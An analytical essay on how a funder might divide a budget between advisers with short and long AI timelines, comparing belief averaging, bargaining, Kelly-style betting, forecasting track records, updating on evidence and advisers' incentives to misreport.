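On that accounting, repayment in 2031 is worth much less to the long camp than the table suggests, because the short camp would have spent some of the same money in ways the long camp likes. If AI hasn't arrived by then and neither camp has changed its relative credences in the later dates, the short camp will give 2031–2040 a 50% chance and the long camp will give it 11%. Suppose the funder then has to divide $100M between projects for those years and projects for later, with logarithmic returns. The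 long camp would value $71M spent its own way as much as $100M spent the short camp's way. In 2027 the equivalent figure is $32M. Control of the budget will therefore matter less to the long camp in 2031 than it does now, so the camp should be reluctant to trade much control today for more control then.

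## When averaging and bargaining give the same allocation

Two camps that both count all the good the funder does can still disagree about how to split the budget and bargain over it. Once they have made every deal that benefits both, their plan is also the best plan under some weighted average (a linear pool) of their credences. Averaging and bargaining then differ only in how much weight each camp gets.

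### Bargaining over the weights

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved a more general version of this for two parties, such as companies or countries, that build an AI system together and must agree on what it should do. The proof also applies to two camps that share a budget, provided they can make a binding agreement about what to do in every contingency and each camp judges the agreement by its own beliefs.

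Let U(x, d) be the good that a plan x does if AI arrives in period d. The short camp's expected value for the plan, V_S(x), is the sum of S(d) U(x, d) over all the periods. The long camp's, V_L(x), is the sum of L(d) U(x, d). Now plot every plan as a point, with V_S on one axis and V_L on the other. If the funder can also choose between plans at random, the points fill a shape with no dents. By definition, a Pareto-efficient plan lies on the upper right edge. Because the shape has no dents, a straight line can touch it at that point without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives a weight w, from 0 to 1, for which the plan maximises

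w V_S(x) + (1 − w) V_L(x).

Both terms contain the same U(x, d), so this is the sum over all the periods of

(w S(d) + (1 − w) L(d)) U(x, d).

The part in the outer brackets is the linear pool, so the plan is the best one under that pool.

Economists have long known of special cases. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, described a syndicate that pays dividends efficiently and so acts like one person, whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of the members.

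In the running example, a linear pool that gives the short camp weight w has a credence of 0.1 + 0.7w in early arrival, so it puts 10 + 70w million dollars into fast projects. Every split between $10M and $80M therefore corresponds to exactly one weight:

| How the funder decides | Fast projects | Short camp's weight in the matching linear pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining, with last year's $20M as the fallback | $20M | 14% |
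| Nash bargaining, with a coin toss as the fallback | $42M | 46% |
| Averaging, with equal trust in the camps | $45M | 50% |
| Equal budgets, each camp responding to the other | $50M | 57% |

### Weights that follow the evidence

An agreement about every contingency has to cover what the funder will do when it learns something. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that an efficient plan can't keep the weights fixed if the parties made different predictions. It has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what was then observed. If S(e) and L(e) are the probabilities that the camps gave to some evidence e, the short camp's new weight is

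w S(e) / (w S(e) + (1 − w) L(e)).

Suppose the funder will spend its $100M after a test of AI's research ability. The short camp gives AI a 60% chance of passing, and the long camp gives it 20%. If the camps start with equal weights and AI passes, multiplying each camp's weight by the chance it gave yields 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 75% and 25%. Someone who thought each camp equally likely to have the right model would reach the same figures by Bayes' rule. Raiffa's method also adjusts the weights of a linear pool this way.

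These predictions fit the camps' timelines if both camps think the probability of a pass is 5/7 if AI will arrive by the end of 2030 and 1/7 if it won't. After a pass, the short camp's credence in early arrival rises to 95% and the long camp's to 36%, and the pooled credence under the new weights is 80%. After a fail, the short camp's weight drops to a third and the pooled credence is 21%.

| | Fast projects if AI passes | Fast projects if AI fails |
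| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights follow the predictions | $80M | $21M |
| Weights stay equal | $65M | $30M |

Before the test, both camps prefer the first plan. The short camp values the improvement as much as having 4% more money, and the long camp values it as much as having 3% more. Each expects the result to support its own forecast, so each is glad to give more influence to the camp that predicts better. The gain is small, but the funder only has to keep a record of the forecasts.

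The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch expects people to change their minds during real negotiations, so the camps should exchange evidence first and apply the rule to whatever disagreement remains.

### Two bettors and a friend who averages them

In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* (2022), the researcher Scott Garrabrant reached a similar conclusion by thinking about bets. The narrator has $100 and thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. Someone offers even odds on either side. The narrator puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, which cancels to a net bet of $20 on heads. A friend called Kelly also has $100, but thinks tails has a 90% chance. By the same method, her net bet is $80 on tails. Together, their net bet is $60 on tails.

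Another friend, Marge, has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right. She averages their credences and gets 65% for tails, so she puts $130 on tails and $70 on heads. Her net bet is $60 on tails, the same as the other two's combined. If everyone had instead put all their money on the side they thought more likely, Marge would have bet $200 on tails, while the other two's bets would have cancelled out.

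The coin lands heads, which leaves the narrator with $120, Kelly with $20 and Marge with $140. The narrator had given heads six times the probability that Kelly had, so Marge now trusts the narrator six times as much as she trusts Kelly, and her credence in heads becomes 53%. In the next round, her net bet is $8 on heads. The narrator bets $24 on heads and Kelly bets $16 on tails, so their combined net bet is the same as Marge's. The narrator now has six times as much money as Kelly, matching Marge's relative trust in them, although neither has changed their mind about the coin.

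Dividing money in this way is called Kelly betting, and it maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. Garrabrant connects it to bargaining by imagining that the narrator has two possible future selves, one who will see heads and owns 60% of the money, and one who will see tails and owns 40%. If the bookmaker pays a profit of only 95 cents on each winning dollar, betting on both sides wastes money, leaving $117 after heads and $78 after tails. The selves can do better with a Nash bargain in which the disagreement point is having no money and each self is weighted by the credence in its outcome. The narrator then bets about $18 on heads and ends up with $117 after heads or $82 after tails.

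The invented funder's formula has the same structure. Maximising p ln x + (1 − p) ln(100 − x) is the same as maximising x^p (100 − x)^(1 − p). So with logarithmic returns, even a single adviser who splits $100M in proportion to her credences chooses the same allocation as a weighted Nash bargain between a future in which AI arrives early and one in which it arrives late.

A market price can be the same kind of average as Marge's. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved that if everyone in a prediction market bets this way, the price is the linear average of the traders' credences, weighted by their wealth. Each result then changes the traders' shares of the wealth exactly as Bayes' rule would change the weights on their credences. In one simulation, 100 traders with equal wealth and fixed beliefs bet repeatedly on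 the same kind of event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those whose credence was close to two thirds. The market's total log score can never fall more than ln(1/w) below that of a trader who started with a share w of the wealth. For two camps with equal weights, that limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, however many predictions they make.

The two camps can stand in for Kelly and the narrator. If each camp divides its own $50M according to its own credences, fast projects get $45M in total. Marge would choose the same amount if she managed the whole $100M.

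### Where the match breaks down

This exact match depends on logarithmic returns. If instead spending ten times as much always achieved twice as much, fast projects would get $46M under separate budgets of $50M and $43M under the linear pool.

The match also depends on early and late success being equally valuable. Suppose both camps agree that an early success is worth 1.4 times a late one. The linear pool then gives fast projects 1.4 × 0.45 / (1.4 × 0.45 + 0.55) of the money, or $53.4M. With separate budgets, the short camp puts $42.4M of its $50M into fast projects and the long camp puts in $6.7M, for a total of $49.2M after rounding. The short camp places a higher expected value on success, 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.32 compared with the long camp's 1.04, because it thinks AI will probably arrive early, when success is worth more. Linear pooling accounts for this difference in a way that equal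 budgets don't. To get $49.2M from a linear pool, the funder would have to give the short camp a weight of only 44%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price. That is hard to believe of a market with only two traders, or a funder with only two camps. When the camps respond to each other's spending, fast projects get $50M instead of $45M. This split is still efficient and corresponds to a weight of 57% for the short camp. But when the funder has more kinds of grant to choose from, uncoordinated camps can end up with a plan that isn't the best under any weights. For example, they may pay for testing and doctoral students when both would prefer to pay for two safety researchers.

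Missing contracts cause a different problem. If the camps' budgets stay at $50M each after the test, and each camp divides its money by its new credences, fast projects get $65M after a pass and $30M after a fail. Both camps had considered this plan worse. The funder can get the better plan by moving budget to the camp that predicted the result, but only if the camps agreed to this in advance. After a pass, the long camp would want to keep the weights equal, because it thinks fast projects should get only $36M. Some evidence is also too vague for a contract. The camps might agree to shift money if AI research "speeds up a lot" and then argue about whether it has.

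Even when the two methods lead to a plan of the same form, the weights can mean different things. When a funder averages credences, a camp's weight should reflect how far the funder trusts its judgement, but in a bargain it depends on what each camp can fall back on. If the fallback is the $20M that fast projects got last year, the short camp has a weight of 14%, however good its forecasts are. After AI passes the test, that weight rises only to 33%, and fast projects get $56M, compared with $80M if the weights had started equal.

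Modesty can also lower a camp's weight. In the market that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, a trader who bets half the Kelly amount acts as if she had averaged her own credence with the market price, and she has half as much influence on that price. If only the long camp did this, the price would be 57% instead of 45%.

Averaging and bargaining can also give different allocations under logarithmic pooling, because the result only produces linear pools. A funder that uses the three-period version can end up with a plan that both camps would want to change, such as one that includes the bet on 2031–2040 that both expected to lose money on.

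Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, nevertheless gives a reason to accept this. He considers a group that recalculates its preferences from its members' current beliefs and values each time they learn something. He assumes that there are at least three possible states of the world, that the group respects unanimous preferences at least when everyone has the same beliefs, and that small changes of opinion don't cause jumps. He shows that the group's preferences then follow Bayes' rule only if it pools beliefs logarithmically and values linearly. Letting the linear weights depend on members' current opinions doesn't help. Critch's rule avoids the problem because its weights also depend on members' earlier predictions, so a funder that knows only its advisers' latest numbers can't use it.

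### Camps that also want different things

So far the camps have differed only in their beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi studied the opposite case, in which the members of a group share their beliefs but have different values. An efficient group then maximises a weighted sum of its members' values, with fixed weights. This result no longer holds when members differ in both beliefs and values.

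Critch and Russell imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 20 units of value from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If they split it equally, each gets 20. If they tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 27. A robot that puts fixed weights on their values can't carry out this plan, because it gives someone the whole cake only if their weight is at least two thirds, and it would then favour the same person whatever the colour. If the weights instead shift toward whoever predicted the colour better, a red cake raises Alice's weight from 50% to 90%, and she gets all of it.

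*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests the rule on a simulated agent that moves across a grid for two owners. One owner wants the agent to reach the first goal and believes its moves always work. The other wants it to reach the second goal and believes each move has a one-in-five chance of failing. In a world where moves always work, the agent set off towards the second goal. It turned towards the first goal after eight successful moves, a run about six times as likely if the first owner is right. The second owner's expected reward then fell sharply. In a world where moves can fail, the first move failed, and the agent ignored the first owner from then on.

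Under an efficient plan, the party that predicts better therefore gains more influence over which values the money serves. One person would choose the same plan if she were unsure which party was right about everything, including what matters. This does no harm when the timeline camps share the same values. But if the short camp also cared less about animals, the funder would spend less on chickens because that camp had forecast AI correctly, which would be an odd reason to do so.

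The funder might prefer to average the camps' beliefs and their values separately. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979) that this can't work in general. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. The group also had to accept any belief that all its members shared, and its decisions had to be Pareto-efficient. The only procedures that meet all these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member.

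Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a sharper result for two people. If they differ in both beliefs and values, and the group has to prefer whatever both of them prefer, one of them must dictate both the group's beliefs and its values. If the group must also side with one of them whenever the other is indifferent, even a dictator can't satisfy the conditions. Mongin notes that the impossibility can disappear when people have identical beliefs or identical values. Camps that disagree only about dates have identical values, so they may avoid it.

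Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, think the fault lies in requiring a group to respect every unanimous preference. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. But one will win and the other will die, so the average value of a duel is −2 whatever the probabilities. A group that averages their values will reject the duel, although both men want it. The three authors see this unanimity as spurious and would require the group to respect its members' shared preferences only when they agree on all the relevant probabilities. Under that weaker condition, the group's beliefs must be a linear combination of its members' beliefs, and its values a linear combination of their values.

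For the invented funder, a modest difference in values changes little. Suppose the short camp thinks an early success is worth 1.4 times a late one, and the long camp thinks they are worth the same. If the funder averages beliefs and values separately, it uses a credence of 45% and a value of 1.2, and fast projects get $49.5M. If it follows Critch's theorem with equal weights, it pairs each camp's values with that camp's own credences, and fast projects get $52.6M. The second figure is higher because the camp that values early success more also expects AI to arrive early.

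## Which method is more accurate

Transformative AI can arrive only once, so a funder can't compare averaging and bargaining over many trials. It can check how averaging formulas have performed on ordinary forecasting questions and how well different groups have predicted AI progress so far. Nobody has a similar record for budgets split between camps. Their accuracy depends mainly on whether each camp's share changes when its predictions come true or fail.

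### Averaging formulas on ordinary questions

Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events, has enough settled questions to compare formulas. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

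A forum user calculated how several formulas would have scored on 856 yes-or-no questions, and then on 330 more recent ones. In both cases, newer forecasts counted more than older ones. The last column comes from a similar analysis of 847 questions in which every forecast counted equally.

| Formula | 856 questions | 330 more recent questions | 847 questions, forecasts counted equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
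| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.090 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.091 | 0.134 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.138 |

The geometric mean of odds, which is the logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no question, ranked first each time, and the arithmetic mean, or linear pool, ranked last. The gap is small, about the difference between a calibrated forecaster who was always 87% sure of the answer, who would score about 0.116, and one who was always 86% sure, who would score about 0.122. The log score is more relevant to the invented funder. If the funder had a budget for each of the 856 questions and divided it between projects suited to "yes" and projects suited to "no", switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean would have been worth as much as a 2% larger budget.

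Giving newer forecasts more weight helped more than changing the formula, and for the arithmetic mean it was worth about 5% of the budget. A researcher who recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default also concluded that the weights matter much more than the formula. Weighting forecasters by quality seemed to work better still. Metaculus's own prediction, which does this, scored 0.110 on 722 questions, although it later did worse than the simpler averages.

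*Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) compared formulas using forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median, and extremising it gave the best Brier score. On Metaculus, extremising with a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and worsened the log score by the equivalent of about 2% of the budget. Extremising may help only when a group is underconfident, as Metaculus forecasters seem to have been before 2020. An older experiment, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, found little difference between the two means, but its probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the formulas give similar answers.

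Choosing whom to include can matter far more than the choice of method. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting bots with ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters. A team of the top ten bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points.

A funder can't directly apply these results to its two camps. Half of the 847 Metaculus questions had at least 78 forecasters. They probably held many separate pieces of information, which favours the logarithmic pool. The two camps are more like rival models, and even the researcher who prefers the geometric mean recommends the arithmetic mean for combining rival models.

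Timelines are also an unusual kind of question. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the crowds predicted, but in some highly consequential areas their forecasts were systematically too high or too low. Ord's essay for Forethought reports that, within five years, the Metaculus community's average forecast of the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from about 50 years to about 5. At least one of those forecasts must be badly wrong, whichever formula the site used.

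AI forecasters could give the funder a cheap extra opinion. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. But nobody knows how far that skill carries over to other kinds of question, such as when transformative AI will arrive.

### What forecasters expected from AI

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been settled. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI later achieved. The last two columns treat each result as a yes-or-no question and give the groups equal weight.

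| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts on AI | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% | 30.6% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
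| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 17.2% | 15.8% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, so no average of their forecasts could have been close to the actual outcomes. The linear pool did slightly better than the logarithmic one because the group closer to certainty was more wrong. For a funder with logarithmic returns, using the linear pool instead of the logarithmic one would have been worth a 12% larger budget on these four questions. Ignoring the superforecasters would have been worth another 47%, though the funder couldn't have known that in 2022. Extremising would have made the pooled forecasts less accurate, since a power of 2 turns a pooled 17% into 4%.

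A little algebra shows why adding more forecasters doesn't fix this. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The average of n forecasts then has an error with variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't. If ρ is 0.5, going from ten forecasters to a thousand only cuts the error from 74% to 71% of a typical forecaster's. Large surveys of AI researchers have had this problem. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022 the researchers thought AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, even though AI could arguably already do it by then.

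Some groups learn from their forecasting mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt made the best calibrated forecasts.

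On all 38 settled questions in the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, which is a large benefit from pooling. But the median didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, so the funder could reasonably include a trend-based forecast alongside those of its advisers.

### Debate and new evidence

The tournament also tested whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more worried, especially about AI in the long run. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they talked for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments.

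Karger and his co-authors find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing faint clues. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon show whether they were right. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, which fits this explanation. The participants were arguing about AI risk rather than timelines, but a funder still shouldn't expect a few long meetings to bring its camps to agreement, and it will probably need a way to decide afterward.

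New evidence seems to change people's minds more. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 and in April and May 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means an impact like electricity's and 9 an impact like agriculture's. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between the two groups.

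The 2050 date for AGI that Lee reported comes from this panel's experts; its superforecasters said 2047. Panelists gave their dates on the assumption that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Without the assumption, the experts' date for a 50% chance of AGI would fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

One of the panel's short-term forecasts already looked likely to be too low before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but on 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel hasn't published newer dates for AGI in its latest wave, from June and July. The Forecasting Research Institute's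 *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* instead covers the consequences of slow or rapid progress.

### Which camp recent events have favoured

Most of this evidence favours the short camp. Todd found that AI company leaders were about the only group that had been too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

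The short camp's record is more mixed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a detailed scenario, AI 2027, in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. After METR's report came out in the autumn, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. That speed-up is the part of the scenario that matters most for a feedback loop, but METR is unsure of Anthropic's overall pace and wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

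The same forecasters also change their minds quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after about three months of new evidence. That is reasonable if the evidence is strong, but a funder would be unwise to treat any one quarter's median as settled.

The most direct comparison of people with shorter and longer timelines is a survey of 421 forecasters about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was very close on some benchmarks. For example, it was 40% on a set of hard maths problems, and the actual result was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity benchmark, the median forecast was 62% and the actual result was 82%. The forecasters also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have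 combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

On the benchmarks, forecasters who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 scored an average of −0.014, while those who expected it later averaged 0.059 (higher is better). Scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, so this difference is tiny and could easily be chance. The comparison is also weak evidence about the invented long camp, since 90% of the forecasters expected such machines by 2040.

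Even better benchmark data may not show which camp is right. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Lifland and Erdil differ in this way. METR's report is more relevant because it bears on the feedback loop Erdil doubts, but it doesn't settle the dispute either.

Recent events therefore justify giving the short camp more weight, but probably not most of the budget. Suppose the funder judges that the short camp would have given the past year's events twice the probability the long camp would have. If the camps started with equal weights, the short camp's weight rises from 50% to 67%. If the camps' credences of 80% and 10% already reflect those events, linear pooling then raises spending on fast projects from $45M to $57M.

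### Choosing weights from a track record

A funder could use Raiffa's method to calculate the weights from past forecasts instead of guessing them. In the tournament, the experts gave each of the four AI results between 2 and 4 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The method multiplies these four ratios, which gives 65. If the groups had started with equal weights, the experts would now have 98.5% of the weight.

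This counts much of the same evidence four times. AI systems that are better than expected at maths are likely to be better than expected at exams too, so after the first surprise the later ones should have been less surprising. If the funder treats the four results as one result of average strength, the ratio is 2.8 and the experts' weight is 74%. The right figure is probably between the two. To find it, the funder would need to know what each group would have predicted for the later results after seeing the earlier ones.

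Which group looks more accurate also depends on the choice of questions. Across all the settled questions, the superforecasters and the experts in each field were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters did better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The AI experts may have been right about AI because they understand it, or because experts in any technology expect it to advance quickly and AI happened to do so. A funder that uses only the AI questions is assuming the first explanation.

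Even forecasters with a good record on short-term questions may not be accurate on long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions that had been settled and their views on long-term risks. If accurate forecasters are spread evenly across both sides of a dispute, weighting them by accuracy won't move the average much. The institute's finding is about existential risk by 2100, though, and short-term accuracy could be more closely linked to forecasts for 2030.

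One of the tournament's questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, will give a more direct answer. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. With equal starting weights, the superforecasters' weight would fall to 10% if he does, but rise only to 52% if he doesn't.

Each year without transformative AI is also evidence. At the constant yearly chances of its arrival worked out earlier, about 33% for the short camp and 3% for the long camp, one such year lowers the short camp's weight from 50% to 41%, and a second lowers it to 32%. The funder can update this way without a panel of judges, but it learns slowly, and the fast projects will be useless by the time the short camp has clearly been proved right. Earlier signs are more useful, provided the advisers honestly report what they expect.

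### Budgets that learn and budgets that don't

If each camp has a fixed share of the budget, this evidence doesn't affect how much money each camp gets. Suppose the funder faces a series of yes-or-no questions, each with its own budget. The short camp always gives yes a probability of 60%, the long camp always gives it 20%, and the answer is yes 60% of the time. If each camp controls half the money and splits it between yes and no according to its own credences, the funder always acts on a probability of 40%. Compared with following the short camp, it loses the equivalent of 8% of each budget.

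If the shares follow the predictions, the total loss has the same limit as in the market of Kelly bettors, however many questions there are. Here, that limit is equivalent to losing half of one budget. With fixed shares, the average loss passes that limit at the ninth question. A linear pool with fixed weights does equally badly, so for accuracy, the choice between fixed and changing weights matters more than whether the funder calls the weights credences or budgets.

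With fixed shares, spending responds even less to new evidence if the camps react to each other's spending, as they did in the one-year game. In the earlier example, the short camp gave AI a 60% chance of passing the test of its research ability, and the long camp gave it 20%. If the camps reacted to each other there, fast projects would get $50M whether AI passed or failed.

### What the camps would pay to find out

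This supports an old objection to moral parliaments, that bargainers have no reason to value information. Research into which view is correct would give some delegates more votes and others fewer. If no delegate can expect to gain votes from it, none will give up much for it. Yet the research could be very valuable to someone who is really unsure.

One reply is to let each delegate make predictions as if its own view were true, so that it expects the research to confirm that view. Someone in the same discussion worried that this would let delegates decide the conclusion in advance. But delegates who have to state their predictions before the research can lose if those predictions turn out to be wrong.

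For moral theories this is somewhat artificial, since a theory about how much animals matter doesn't usually predict what a study will find. Timeline camps do make different predictions. If the funder updates their weights on the test result, a pass takes the short camp from 50% to 75%, and a fail takes it to 33%. The short camp gives a pass a 60% chance, so it expects an average weight of 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 33%, or 58%. The long camp gives a pass a 20% chance and would have 25% after a pass and 67% after a fail, so it expects 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 67%, which is also 58%. Each camp expects to gain weight at the other's expense, so they can't both be right. Someone who trusts the camps equally gives a pass a 40% chance and expects the short camp's weight to stay at 50% on average.

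Suppose the funder can run the test before it spends the $100M. With logarithmic returns, the most that each camp would give up to pay for it depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Fast projects after a pass | Fast projects after a fail | Short camp would pay up to | Long camp would pay up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal budgets, fixed | $50M | $50M | $0 | $0 |
| Budgets that follow the predictions | $75M | $33M | $16M | $14M |
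| Linear pool, with weights that follow the predictions | $80M | $21M | $18M | $15M |

The first two rows assume that each camp responds to the other's spending. A funder acting on its pooled credence of 45% would pay up to $16M for the test, so camps whose budgets follow the predictions value it about as much as the funder should. The objection holds when budget shares are fixed, but is mostly wrong when they change.

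These sums are large because the test is unusually informative. Both camps think AI is five times as likely to pass if it will be transformative by the end of 2030 as if it won't. Another benchmark on which they expect the same score would not change either camp's share. Before paying for a study, the funder should ask both camps to write down what they expect it to find, and prefer studies on which their answers are far apart. Checking again inside an AI company whether AI is still speeding up research would probably be a better choice than another maths exam.

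## Whether advisers report their beliefs honestly

Written forecasts are useful only if advisers report what they believe. An adviser who knows that her forecast affects funding has a reason to misreport it, even if all she wants is to reduce existential risk. If she is sure that the right credence is 80%, she will think the pooled credence of 45% is a mistake, and she can partly correct it by exaggerating her own. An adviser who accepts the equal weight view has no reason to exaggerate, because she wants the funder to use the average of what the advisers believe.

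### Exaggerating under an average

Under the linear pool with equal weights, each percentage point in a camp's report moves $0.5M into or out of fast projects. The short camp wants $80M for fast projects but expects only $45M if both camps report honestly. If it reports 100% while the long camp stays honest, fast projects get $55M. That is still less than the short camp wants, so it has no reason to report less than 100%. The long camp wants $10M for fast projects and reports 0% for the same reason. Fast projects then get $50M, as they do under separate budgets.

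The two results match because a report of 100% has the same effect as putting a whole $50M budget into fast projects. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) makes the same point about taxes. In Ontario, households could choose whether their property taxes paid for public or separate schools, so the division of the money was an average of their choices, weighted by the tax each household paid.

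Keeping the reports secret doesn't make them more honest, because neither camp needs to know the other's number to choose its own. The short camp does best by reporting 100% unless the long camp reports more than 60%, and the long camp does best by reporting 0% unless the short camp reports less than 20%.

Under the logarithmic pool, a single report of 0% or 100% decides the result, and if one camp reports each, the formula has no answer. The funder therefore has to cap the reports, for example at 1% and 99%. Even then, a camp that exaggerates alone gains far more than it would under the linear pool:

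| Who exaggerates | Fast projects, linear pool | Fast projects, logarithmic pool with caps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $45M | $40M |
| Only the short camp | $55M | $77M |
| Only the long camp | $40M | $17M |
| Both | $50M | $50M |

The last row depends on where the funder caps reports. If it allowed reports from 5% to 99%, two exaggerating camps would send $70M to fast projects under the logarithmic pool and $52M under the linear one. Learning the weights from experience doesn't protect the funder either. Neyman and Roughgarden show that if experts can report anything, no method of learning weights for the logarithmic pool can guarantee results close to those of the best fixed weights. One expert can give almost no probability to something that then happens, and the pool may never make up the loss. Their method works because they assume experts are calibrated, which advisers who exaggerate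 to move money are not.

Exaggeration can also favour the adviser with the middle view. Suppose three advisers with equal weights want $80M, $60M and $10M of a $100M budget to go to fast projects. If they report honestly, the average is $50M. If they report strategically, the outer two say $100M and $0, and the middle one says $80M, which brings the average to the $60M she wanted. Renault and Trannoy prove that there is always a single equilibrium amount. To find it, the funder lists the advisers from the one who wants most to the one who wants least and adds up their weights one by one, stopping before the last adviser. The equilibrium is the median of these running totals and the amounts the advisers want, all as percentages. Here the running totals are 33 and 67, and the median of 10, 33, 60, 67 and 80 is 60.

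In the two-camp example, exaggeration moves only $5M from slow projects to fast ones. The larger problem is that the funder no longer learns what its advisers think. If the long camp's real credence rose from 10% to 40%, it would still report 0%. With constant returns, exaggeration by the short camp alone would raise the pooled credence from 45% to 55% and move all $100M from slow projects to fast ones.

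### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's payment according to the probability she gave to what happened. It is proper if she expects the highest payment from reporting her real credence. The Brier score and the log score are both proper, as long as the forecaster cares only about the payment.

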